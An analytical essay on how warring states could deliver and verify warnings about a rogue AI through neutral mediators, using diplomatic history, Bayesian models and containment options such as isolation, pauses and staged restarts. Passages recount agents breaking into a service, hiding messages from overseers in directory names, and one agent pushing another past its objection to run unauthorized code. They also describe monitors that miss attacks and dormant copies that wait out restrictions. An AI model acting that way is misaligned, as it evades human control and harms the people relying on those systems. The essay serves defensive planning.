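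Churchill wanted the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, to deliver the message to Stalin personally, but Cripps was reluctant, and it went to a deputy foreign minister more than two weeks later. A further telegram to Cripps, dated April 5 in the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941), suggested that Stalin should begin defensive preparations and seek allies. Britain was short of allies and would have given the same sensible advice even if no attack were coming.

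Stalin had distrusted the sender, Churchill, for years. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* notes that Churchill had campaigned in 1927 for Britain to break off relations with the Soviet Union. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the Russian historian Kirill Anderson describes Soviet military intelligence documents that dismissed some warnings as British provocations meant to drag the Soviet Union into the war.

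Stalin did not trust warnings from his own people either. On June 21, the day before Germany attacked, his ambassador in Berlin, Vladimir Dekanozov, reported signs of an imminent invasion. According to another Weapons and Warfare article, Stalin evidently concluded that British agents had fed Dekanozov false information. He could therefore dismiss the warning without accusing Dekanozov of disloyalty. Once Stalin had decided that Britain was behind the story, everyone who repeated it seemed to be another victim of the deception, and further reports could only make the supposed plot look larger.

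A motive to lie makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but it does not usually make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stalin put the chance of an attack at 40%, and that Britain was certain to warn him if an attack was coming and 80% likely to warn him if not. The warning should then have raised his estimate to about 45%. It should have lowered his estimate only if Britain was more likely to warn him when no attack was coming than when one was. B's generals could make the mistake of concluding that there must be no rogue AI in the data centers because A wants them shut down.

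Stalin had a better excuse for doubting the warnings he received before June because, as Anderson notes, many of them gave different days for the attack. People lose faith in a source when the date it gave passes without an attack, but Germany had postponed its invasion, so an early date could have been right when it was sent. If A's analysts expect the agents to reach B's power grid by Friday, A should tell B what might delay them. Otherwise, if nothing happens by Friday, it will look like proof that A was lying.

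### Two Swiss faxes

Switzerland has carried messages between Washington and Tehran since 1980. In May 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran, Tim Guldimann, faxed Washington a document that offered to settle almost every dispute between the United States and Iran. Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax* says it came on plain paper. Iran would negotiate over its nuclear program, its support for terrorism and its hostility to Israel in return for security guarantees, an end to sanctions and a promise that the United States would not try to change Iran's government.

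Nobody disputes that Guldimann sent the fax, but sources disagree about who wrote the offer. In a covering note, he reported that Iran's leaders agreed with 85 to 90% of the text, which raised the question of who was responsible for the rest. According to the conservative magazine American Thinker (2008), two former officials, Richard Armitage and Lawrence Wilkerson, said that the State Department had doubted whether Iran's senior leaders had approved the offer, partly because it was so unlike the authoritative messages the department was receiving from Iran. Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum* goes further and calls the document the work of a disgruntled Swiss diplomat. The Nation's *Is the Bush Administration Lying About Iran?* treats it as a real Iranian offer, which two former officials believed Washington had missed.

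The last two accounts both come from partisans in a quarrel about American policy. Armitage and Wilkerson's objection deserves more weight, because comparing a message with earlier ones from the same government is a reasonable test. But the test can fail, because an offer to end decades of hostility ought to look different from routine messages, as would a government's first warning about a rogue AI.

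Washington also had doubts about the sender that would have applied even to an authentic offer. Frontline reports that the State Department thought Iran's reformist government was weak and was promising more than it could deliver, and that the White House saw no need to negotiate after its victory in Iraq. Officials may therefore have used uncertainty about Guldimann to justify a decision they would have made anyway. According to Arms Control Wonk (2006), an American official later said that Washington had rebuked the Swiss foreign ministry for exceeding its mandate.

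The Swiss channel worked much better on January 3, 2020, hours after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, 2020) describes an encrypted fax that the United States sent through the Swiss embassy in Tehran, urging Iran not to escalate. It arrived on a machine in a sealed room, and the ambassador, Markus Leitner, hand-delivered the message to the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif. Zarif replied by calling the US secretary of state a bully, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, but the exchanges continued. After Iran fired missiles at a base in Iraq housing American troops, it used the channel to tell Washington that it would not retaliate further (Baek, *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via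 Swiss Embassy*).

Leitner's task was simpler than Guldimann's. Swiss diplomats call the role "the postman", and in January 2020 Leitner had a short text from a government that clearly wanted him to deliver it. Iran could watch what American forces did next, and Washington could see whether more missiles came. Both governments also wanted to avoid a war, so neither had much reason to question a message that helped them do so. A request that B hurt itself would be harder to deliver.

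Encryption probably protected the fax only as far as the embassy. If the Swiss decrypted it there, Zarif still had to trust them to pass on the text accurately.

### Denials in 2026

The United States and Iran were using go-betweens again in 2026, this time during a war. On July 26 Xinhua's *Iran says exchange of messages with U.S. continues through mediators* (2026) quoted Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as saying American messages were coming through mediators including Pakistan and Qatar. At about the same time, APA's *Iran denies reports of seeking talks with US in Geneva or Pakistan* (2026) said the ministry had denied that the two sides were exchanging any messages.

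In September Baghaei denied that Pakistan's interior minister had brought an American message to Tehran, and said the minister knew of no such message. Vetogate's *الخارجية الإيرانية تنفي تلقي رسالة أمريكية عبر مسئول باكستاني* (2026) reported the denial, along with Iranian press reports that a senior Pakistani might bring one within days. ARY News' *Iran media denies Trump claim that Tehran asked US not to strike* (2026) reported that in August an Iranian news agency had also denied President Trump's claim that Iran had asked him to hold off on new strikes.

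In none of these cases did a mediator say it had carried a message that the supposed sender then denied. The September story came from the press, and the August one from Trump. Still, they suggest that a public denial is weak evidence that no message exists, since a government at war may not want its people to know that it is talking to the enemy. If B asked A about the note publicly, A might deny having sent a true warning to avoid looking weak, so B would get a better answer by asking privately.

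### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a go-between who only wants peace should not be trusted when urging one side to give way.

Kydd begins with two mediators who delivered much the same message. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe it, and Britain fought. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were telling the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have given his warning whether or not he believed it, whereas Russia sympathized with Serbia and would not have advised it to give up territory unnecessarily.

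A mediator who favors neither side also has Haig's problem. In Kydd's model, one state decides how much to concede to another without knowing whether the other would fight. In Kydd's example, the first state holds 60% of a disputed territory and would have a 40% chance of winning a war. The mediator has a hint about the other state's willingness to fight, and the hint is right 60% of the time.

Suppose the mediator gets a hint that the other side would not fight, and the first state believes whatever the mediator says. By Kydd's formulas, if the mediator reports the hint honestly, the first state offers 50% of the territory and the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator lies and says the other side would fight, the offer rises to about 58% and the chance of war falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie. Since such a mediator would say "they will fight" whatever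 the hint, the first state should ignore the warning.

A mediator will be honest only if it also dislikes giving the territory away. If war harms the mediator as much as it harms the first state, then with these values the mediator must care about the territory at least 78% as much as that state does. If it cares more than about 138% as much, it will hide real dangers to prevent a concession.

Suppose that N is terrified of rogue AIs and has no other interest in the war. N privately thinks there is a 3% chance that A's warning is true. In the earlier model with invented numbers, B should shut down its data centers only if that chance is above 10%, so an honest N would tell B to leave them running. But a shutdown in B would not hurt N, while a rogue AI could spread to N's own hospitals and banks. N would therefore prefer to tell B that the warning looks sound, and it would say the same if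 it thought the chance was 30%. Because N would endorse the warning in either case, its endorsement should not change B's estimate.

B should take N more seriously if N's own banks run on the two data centers, because N would then lose something from a false alarm. An ally of B would be more persuasive for the same reason. Since N fears rogue AIs, B should also listen carefully if N says it thinks A is lying. Kydd cites earlier work by Randall Calvert, in which advice against an adviser's known bias is especially informative.

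### Replies to Kydd

Kydd acknowledges a counterargument to his own example. The political scientist Andrew Stigler held that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the threat of invasion was not important. If Stigler is right, Chernomyrdin's success shows little about biased mediators.

Other models seem to contradict Kydd's. Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible about whether a side would fight, and Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased ones are not credible about military power. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005) attributes much of this disagreement to definitions. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers a settlement somewhere between the two sides' positions, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care what the settlement is. All of these researchers find that a mediator who wants only peace is ineffective, which is the finding that matters most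 for a frightened N.

*The Honest Broker* models a different problem, which suggests how N could be believed. Two sides might cooperate, but each fears that the other will exploit it, and a mediator has information about how trustworthy each one is. In a single encounter, the parties can believe a mediator who would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploited. B could trust N's endorsement more if N had shown that it feared A winning a battle with a false alarm about as much as it feared a rogue AI. A neutral state between two large neighbors might well feel that way, since a neighbor that won suddenly could threaten it next.

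Reputation can also help keep a mediator honest. Even a somewhat biased mediator has a reason to tell the truth if it expects to deal with the same parties again, though a strong enough bias still outweighs that reason. Switzerland has a good deal to lose after four decades as a go-between for Washington and Tehran. But this incentive is weaker when N is most frightened, because leaders who think the agents could bring down their country within a month will not worry much about whether anyone uses them as a go-between in ten years.

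In the model in *Biased Mediation*, the parties accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too high, and a mediator they have accepted can be as effective as a neutral one. B might therefore learn something from A's choice of go-between, and from whether B would have agreed to it in peacetime. But neither side has much choice if N has the only working embassies.

The mediators Kydd writes about can rarely show anyone another government's willingness to fight, but when the warning is about a rogue AI, N may be able to show B a server. If the agents have reached N's own networks, N can give B stronger evidence than its opinion by inviting B's engineers to inspect those networks, or by disconnecting its own machines at its own expense.

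### Crypto AG and the neutral's equipment

N could be completely honest and still give B a compromised channel. The Swiss company Crypto AG, for example, sold rigged cipher machines. According to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*, the company supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. American and West German intelligence jointly bought it in 1970.

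GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, says that most of the Swiss government knew little about the Crypto AG operation. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. It collected details of the ciphers to read the weak machines' traffic itself, and later did so with American consent. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it, because the intelligence service did not share what it knew. The defense minister in office in 2019 was the first to hear of the operation.

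A minister in Bern could therefore have sincerely told a customer that Switzerland had no part in any spying through Crypto AG. But the parliamentary delegation found that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for it. The delegation also pointed out that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign agencies a reason to use one as cover.

The parliamentary report describes eavesdropping, not forgery. But if two ministries treated the use of a weak cipher as proof of who sent a message, an agency that could break the cipher might also be able to forge messages. B should assume that N's equipment could have a hidden owner, and rely on keys and devices that B can examine. The delegation gave similar advice to its own government. It believed that Crypto AG had never sold the Swiss authorities weak machines, and thought it important that the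 authorities could inspect the machines they bought or even influence their design.

Suspicion of Swiss cipher machines does not seem to have destroyed trust in Switzerland as a go-between. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992, but still accepted the American fax sent through the Swiss in January 2020. Journalists published the full story of the company's ownership a month later, and governments reacted very little. Swissinfo suggests that complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. Iran may also have cared less about secrecy than about getting the message, since the Americans already knew what they had written.

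### Carrying against vouching

N could limit itself to carrying A's note in a sealed envelope, with a signature or tag that B can check. N's opinions, bias and competence would then matter much less, but B could easily ignore an unexplained envelope from an enemy.

N could instead explain the note and vouch for it. Its ambassador could tell B what A meant by "escaped" or report how frightened A's officials looked. This would help with an ambiguous warning but would also bring back Guldimann's problem, because B could not tell where A's message stopped and N's began. A British envoy in Beijing had this problem in November 1950. After delivering an official note about Korea, he added as "his personal view" that a demilitarized zone might help. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* (Holmes, 1950) reports that the Chinese vice foreign minister asked whether the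 envoy was not speaking officially.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, give a stronger reason to be careful about vouching. They consider mediators who know only what the two sides tell them. If B believed N and N believed A, A could deceive B by lying to N. If B did not believe N, A would have no reason to lie to N, but N could not use what it learned. Fey and Ramsay prove that no such mediator, biased or neutral, can achieve an outcome that the two sides could not have reached on their own. They also reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediators who only passed on information, with no outside source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

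Their comparison assumes that the two sides can talk to each other directly, but A and B cannot. When governments have no other way to communicate, carrying a message between them is valuable even if the carrier adds nothing to it. The result still matters for vouching, because if N's ambassador has only A's word that the agents exist, saying "we believe A" adds nothing to A's own statement. Robert Gates, the American envoy who visited India and Pakistan in 1990, added information by sharing American intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that a war would help neither country.

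N can deliver A's warning and also report its own findings if it keeps the two apart. Its ambassador could hand over A's sealed note and a separate letter in N's own name explaining what N has checked and how. If N has found the agents on its own servers, it should say so in the letter and include a sample. If N has checked nothing, it should say that too, so that nobody in B mistakes delivery of the note for an endorsement.

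### Two neutrals

A second neutral would help most in keeping a warning from getting lost. Suppose that each of two routes fails to deliver 10% of A's notes. If the failures are independent, both copies of a note go missing only 1% of the time. But if half of each route's failures have a common cause, such as a flaw in cable software that both embassies use or a rogue AI in both their networks, both copies go missing about 5% of the time, and the second neutral adds much less safety than it seemed to. A would do better to pick neutrals with different suppliers and to send one copy on paper.

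B also has to decide whether one copy is enough. If it required both, either neutral could block a warning, and 19% of true warnings would not get through, assuming the two channels fail independently. One copy is enough if it has a valid signature, but if the warning is unsigned, two matching copies give some protection against tampering by either neutral.

The gain from two endorsements depends on where each neutral got its information. Suppose B initially thinks A's warning has a 10% chance of being true, and a neutral with its own evidence endorses 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones.

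| What B has received | Chance that the warning is true |
|---|---|
| A's note alone | 10% |
| An endorsement from one neutral with its own evidence | 31% |
| A second endorsement that only repeats the first | 31% |
| A second endorsement based on separate evidence | 64% |

B's diplomats would find it hard to tell a repeated endorsement from an independent one, because both would arrive as official messages from a respected government, much as the British and Dutch reports about China reached the American embassy in Moscow. B should ask each neutral who told it and what it has seen for itself, even if the answer takes an extra hour.

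Using two neutrals also doubles the number of people who can leak the warning and produces two translations that may disagree. B's generals could cite a difference between "escaped" and "may have escaped" as proof of a trick. A can avoid most such disagreements by supplying the translation itself. Pakistan and Qatar both carried American messages to Iran in 2026, so a warring government can find more than one willing go-between. But two states that depend on the same powerful state may not be truly independent of each other.

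## Responding to a warning that cannot be confirmed

Suppose A's signature on the note is valid and B has no reason to think anyone stole the key. B's committee knows who is warning it, but it doesn't know whether rogue agents are running in the two data centers or A just wants those machines off before an attack, and it may not find out in time. It can still respond, because its options differ greatly in how much B would lose by choosing them and how easily B could undo them.

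| Response | What B loses | How B undoes it | What a liar gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search its own logs | Engineers' time | Nothing to undo | Almost nothing |
| Call back by a second route | Hours, perhaps a day | Nothing to undo | A hint that B takes the note seriously |
| Isolate some systems, for example by cutting the data centers off from the public internet but not from hospitals and air defenses | Some services | Reconnects the cables | A small disruption |
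| Pause some computing, such as AI agents and large training jobs | Unfinished work | Resumes from saved copies | A delay to B's AI projects |
| Shut down widely | Much of what its banks, hospitals and forces rely on | Restarts everything, over days or weeks | Everything it wanted |

B can start on the first two at once, whatever it thinks of A's honesty.

Gruetzemacher's framework similarly sorts responses into three classes of increasing severity. The lowest covers closer monitoring and isolating machines, up to a single data center. The next covers shutting down networks or whole regions of cloud computing. The highest covers cutting off power and factories, which would require extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. Gruetzemacher also thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three. A's note names exactly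 two, so either A has seen only part of the problem or it chose those two for some other reason.

A clean log search should reassure B less than it probably would. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. B's engineers would be looking for something different, but suppose that their search also misses half of all real agents and never raises a false alarm. If B thought there was a 7.5% chance that the warning was true, a clean search would lower that to 3.9%. Repeating the search with the same tools might not lower it further, because an agent that evaded those tools once could evade them every time.

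### A step that costs little

In the earlier model with invented numbers, a full shutdown cost 1, averted half of a loss of 20, and made sense only if the chance of a real rogue AI was above 10%. Suppose B can also isolate the two data centers from the public internet, which costs 0.1 and averts 30% of the loss. Isolation averts 6 if the warning is true, so it makes sense if the chance is above 0.1/6, or about 1.7%.

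With a lying rate of 10%, a warning had a 7.5% chance of being true, which was too low to justify a full shutdown. But B should isolate the data centers, because doing so gains 6 if the warning is true and loses 0.1 either way, for an average gain of 0.35 (0.075 × 6 − 0.1).

Having this option also makes a full shutdown harder to justify. Going from isolation to a full shutdown averts a further loss of 4 but adds a loss of 0.9, so B should do it only if the chance is above 22.5%.

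A liar gains less from isolation than from a full shutdown. If isolation is worth 0.5 to A, compared with 5 for a full shutdown, and each lie still carries a penalty of 1, A loses by lying when B only isolates the data centers. However, if A stopped lying altogether, B could believe every warning and would be tempted to shut down fully each time, which would give A a reason to lie again. The two sides would settle into another mixed equilibrium. A would lie in about 2.8% of the months without a rogue AI, and B would shut down fully after one warning in nine and isolate the data centers after the others. B's net benefit would be about 22% of the damage it expects from rogue AIs, compared with zero when it had no partial step.

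B could do slightly better by committing never to go beyond isolation on A's word alone. A would then have no reason to lie, and B would avoid about 24% of the damage. B could still shut down fully if its own engineers found agents. The promise would be hard to keep when a frightening warning arrives, so B should write the limit into its emergency orders in peacetime.

None of this deters a forger who uses A's name, since the forger gains 0.5 even from isolation and gives up almost nothing. But isolation lets B tolerate many more forgeries. It remains worthwhile until false warnings arrive in about 48% of the months without a rogue AI, compared with 7.3% for full shutdowns.

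### Where small steps fail

Isolation could be useless against an AI that moves quickly. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped its operators but has not yet established itself on spare machines. Cutting off two data centers would help most during that window, but it would do little against a swarm of simpler agents already spread across cloud servers and household devices. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

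Isolation is such a small burden that it can be worth doing even if it usually fails. At a 7.5% chance of a real rogue AI, it is worthwhile if it averts more than about 7% of the loss. The greater danger is that B takes this step and then relaxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a partial fix that failed almost immediately. After agents had compromised an internal service, engineers removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase a message board the agents had improvised there. By July 8, the day the rebuilt service appears in OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access and made a new board by hiding messages in directory names.

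Repeated false alarms could also make the people who respond to them less effective. Suppose that each one makes B's staff a tenth less effective at isolating machines. After ten, isolation would avert only about 10% of the loss, and it would be worth doing only if the warning had more than a 4.8% chance of being true. After fifteen, even a 7.5% chance would not justify it. At one false alarm every ten months, reaching fifteen would take longer than most wars last, but a forger could send that many in a week.

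Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a related problem with ongoing harms, such as the psychological harm that chatbots do to some users. If such a harm always counts as a reason to escalate, escalation becomes meaningless. They suggest responding to abnormal changes in its rate or severity instead. B could similarly treat a sudden flood of warnings as an attack on the channel, search its logs automatically after each warning, and isolate machines only when a warning contains new evidence. That would protect B's staff, though a forger could also send a flood to hide a true warning sent by A.

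A false warning may help A even if B does not comply, because A could see which machines B disconnects first, how long that takes, and which backup radar comes on. If this information were worth 0.6 to A, a lie that led only to isolation would bring A a benefit of 1.1 and a loss of 1, so A would again have reason to lie.

B could make its reactions less informative by isolating the same data centers on random days when no warning has arrived. In the model, four drills a year would cause a loss of 0.4, less than half the loss from one full shutdown. The drills would also give the staff practice. B should leave its most secret backups out of the drills, and send A the same brief receipt whatever it decides to do.

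### Asking the sender to pay

B could also tell A to pause its own comparable systems first, so that A would have to give something up to continue a lie.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such sacrifices can be convincing. He distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs, by paying in advance for something like a troop mobilization, or tie their hands, by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a leader who did not mean it would not find it worthwhile. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

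Fearon was writing about threats and commitments, but a similar calculation applies to warnings. A loses 1 by lying and gains 5 if B shuts down fully, so an extra sacrifice of more than 4 would leave a lying A worse off. In an earlier example, an honest A saved 10 whenever B acted on a true warning, so any sacrifice between 4 and 10 would deter a liar but still be worthwhile for an honest A. An honest A might also lose less from the pause, since it would want to clean its own machines anyway. But if shutting down B's data centers would win A a major battle, A's gain from lying could be 50, and no sacrifice that an honest A was willing to make would show that its warning was true.

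*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds signals with installment costs, which the sender bears over time. A pause is one such signal because A loses more computing every hour. A could promise a three-day pause and restart its machines after one day, so B should match A's pause hour by hour instead of complying fully at the start.

The other is reducible costs, which the sender pays now but can recover by doing what it said it would do. Evacuating civilians, for instance, is expensive but reduces the losses in a later war. Quek notes that just before Khrushchev proposed a settlement in October 1962, one of the reports he received said that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. If A's hospitals were switching to paper records and its railways to manual signals, B would have some evidence that A really expected to shut down its own networks.

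Quek tested all four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about one country threatening another over territory. Each signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10. All four could make the threat more credible at a cost of 10, but only reducible costs did so at a cost of 2. The participants were members of the public judging an invented threat, and the experiments measured what they found believable, not whether they were right. Still, the results suggest a token pause by A would do little to persuade B.

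Costly signals also may not rule out bluffing. Fearon admits that the logic preventing bluffs in the model does not seem to work in every real case. One explanation, from Slantchev (2005) in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, is that mobilizing troops is expensive but also improves a state's chances of winning, so a bluffer might do it too. Altman and Quek (2024) likewise conclude that tilting the military balance and paying some costs in advance plausibly explain much of what states do, even during wars. If A disconnected its military networks from the internet, it would lose some services but also protect itself from B's hackers, so a government about to attack might do the same.

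### How to fake a sacrifice

A could also pretend to pause. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily somebody can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show. A pause is quite easy to fake:

- A could switch off old machines, or ones already due for maintenance.
- It could move the work to an ally's data centers beforehand.
- It could cut a data center's outside connections, so that B saw no traffic, while the machines inside carried on.

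A satellite might show B that a building was still giving off heat, but not what its computers were doing. Even a sincere pause can be hard to judge from outside. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, but some other research continued. An outsider could not easily have worked out from the announcement how much computing had stopped.

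If B asked for better proof, A might have to reveal where its most important machines were. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, recognizes this tension between transparency and security and recommends practicing costly signals in exercises with rivals as well as allies. A and B could use such an exercise to agree on which data centers were comparable and what a real pause would look like from outside. Engineers from a state with no stake in the war could also inspect both sides' evidence, if A and B let them in.

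### Pausing together

If neither side will go first, they could agree through N to pause at the same time, for instance at 3 a.m. on Friday by a clock that both trust. They would have to allow for slow messages and keep communication lines running so that either side could report a problem.

It would be safer to pause for one hour, check, and extend the pause an hour at a time. If a 72-hour shutdown is worth 5 to A and the benefit grows steadily, a lie that gains only the first hour is worth about 0.07, far less than the 1 that A loses by lying. But the benefit may not grow steadily. A missile attack could need only an hour without air defenses, so both sides would probably insist on excluding air defenses from the pause.

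A mutual pause is also less convincing when it would hurt one side more than the other. If B's economy and army relied on AI much more than A's did, A could send a false warning, pause as agreed, and still gain an advantage. The two sides might need to pause for different lengths of time, such as ten hours in A for every hour in B, and would probably argue about the ratio while the agents kept spreading.

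### Pausing unless somebody proves it false

On August 18, 2026, after the July break-in, OpenAI announced a rule for alarms that its staff cannot quickly disprove. A monitoring system watches its AI models' actions and reasoning, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe problems.

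The rule makes sense inside a company. The responders own the machines, can read the logs, and know that their own monitor raised the alarm. If they pause by mistake, they lose some computing time.

Suppose B adopted the same rule for warnings from A. B's engineers could almost never prove in 30 minutes that no agents were hiding in a data center, so anybody who could get a warning accepted would also get a pause. If each pause lasted six hours and a forger sent a new warning after every restart, B's systems would run for half an hour and then stop for six hours, which would keep them off 92% of the time. A forger could instead send a single warning half an hour before an attack.

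Deadlines can also stop people from thinking. During the July break-in, one AI agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent dropped its objections. This example involved AI agents, but officials may also treat a deadline as a reason to obey. B should set its own deadlines and be suspicious of any in A's note.

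The automatic safeguards that Gruetzemacher calls circuit breakers avoid this problem because they respond to measurements. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their instruments pass a limit. Gruetzemacher thinks such safeguards are better suited to accidents, where a quick interruption may be enough, than to an AI working against its operators. They are also generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

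B could adapt OpenAI's rule by making its own monitors more sensitive for a few days after a warning from A, and pausing by default only if they then detected something at the addresses in the warning. To trigger a pause, a forger would have to plant traces on B's machines as well as send a warning. But B would also respond more slowly to agents its monitors could not detect, so it should still isolate the data centers when a serious warning arrives.

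### When to raise the alarm

The number of false warnings B receives also depends on how sure A must be before it sends a warning. Existing rules mostly concern when a company should report to its own government, but they illustrate some of the options for setting a reporting threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines in European and American rules, and describe Chinese guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to make a "national security case" for each advanced AI system before releasing it, and then report anything that weakened a claim in that case. Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for involving other countries.

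| Scheme | What sets off a report | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Harm that has already happened, in almost every case | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or damage, but also a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
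| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* | Any event that weakens a claim in a system's national security case | 24 hours |
| Gomez and colleagues | Loss of developer control, escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or help with weapons of mass destruction | Immediately, before anyone confirms harm |

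A's analysts have seen agents copying themselves, but nobody has been hurt yet. The European rules would probably not require a report yet, but California's might if the agents had deceived their developer. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the case at once, because by the time anyone confirmed harm, it could be too late to help. Governments must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization for the same reason.

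The eight criteria have a serious gap in wartime. The second excludes any incident that existing rules leave out, and those rules often leave out military AI. In a trial on ten incidents, it excluded a case of military AI targeting. A's cyber command could easily classify a rogue AI as a military matter, so A and B should agree that loss of control counts as an incident no matter who owns the system.

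Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that a threshold is useful only if somebody has the data to tell whether it has been met. Some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any AI developer's systems, and investigators found them through national intelligence and journalism. A's warning would also depend on intelligence.

A low threshold for sending a warning is acceptable if B's first response takes little effort and causes little disruption. A and B could agree that a report of "suspected" agents requires B only to search its logs, and that a request for isolation must include evidence that B can check. B should base its response on the evidence rather than on how serious A says the threat is, because a liar would always choose the more serious category.

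### Proof for an all-clear

After B has isolated its data centers, it may receive a second note saying that the danger is over. A could be wrong about this even if it is honest, since it can't see everything on B's machines.

In the model, B should isolate the data centers when it thinks the chance of a rogue AI is above 1.7%, and reconnect them when it thinks the chance is below that. The strength of the evidence B needs depends on how far its current estimate is from this threshold. Before any warning, B thinks the chance is 1%, so it should isolate the data centers if a warning is at least about 1.7 times as likely to arrive when there is a rogue AI as when there isn't. But if B's engineers have since found agents and think there is a 90% chance that they are rogue, B should reconnect only if an all-clear is more than 500 times as likely to arrive when the danger is over as when it is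 not.

A signature could hardly provide that much assurance. Suppose a rogue AI or an enemy could forge a signed all-clear in just one emergency in a hundred. A signed all-clear would then be at most 100 times as likely to arrive when B is safe as when it is in danger, and B should still put the chance of danger at about 8%. Once B has found agents, it needs to clean and inspect its machines, whatever A tells it. If a search has found nothing and the chance of danger is already down to 3.9%, the all-clear needs to be only about 2.4 times as likely to arrive when B is safe as when it is in danger.

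B could build this difference into its orders by letting one duty officer isolate a data center but requiring three officials to approve a restart. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

B should restart in stages and avoid announcing the restart in advance. The dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns about could come with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI once governments lift their restrictions. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and keeping them there until engineers have verified that the threat is gone.

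But strict rules for restarting help a liar, because they make every false alarm last longer. If three days of isolation are worth 0.5 to A and the benefit grows steadily, then after six days the benefit equals what A loses by lying, and lying becomes worthwhile again if isolation lasts any longer. B could limit this by letting isolation lapse after 72 hours if A's warning is the only evidence, and continuing it for as long as necessary if B's engineers have found agents.

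An agent could outlast such a limit by hiding well for three days. After one clean search, the chance of a real agent would still be 3.9%, too high for B to reconnect safely. Three clean searches would bring the chance down to about 1%, if each missed half of all real agents and they did not all miss the same ones. B would therefore need three teams with different tools, and should have them ready before the war.
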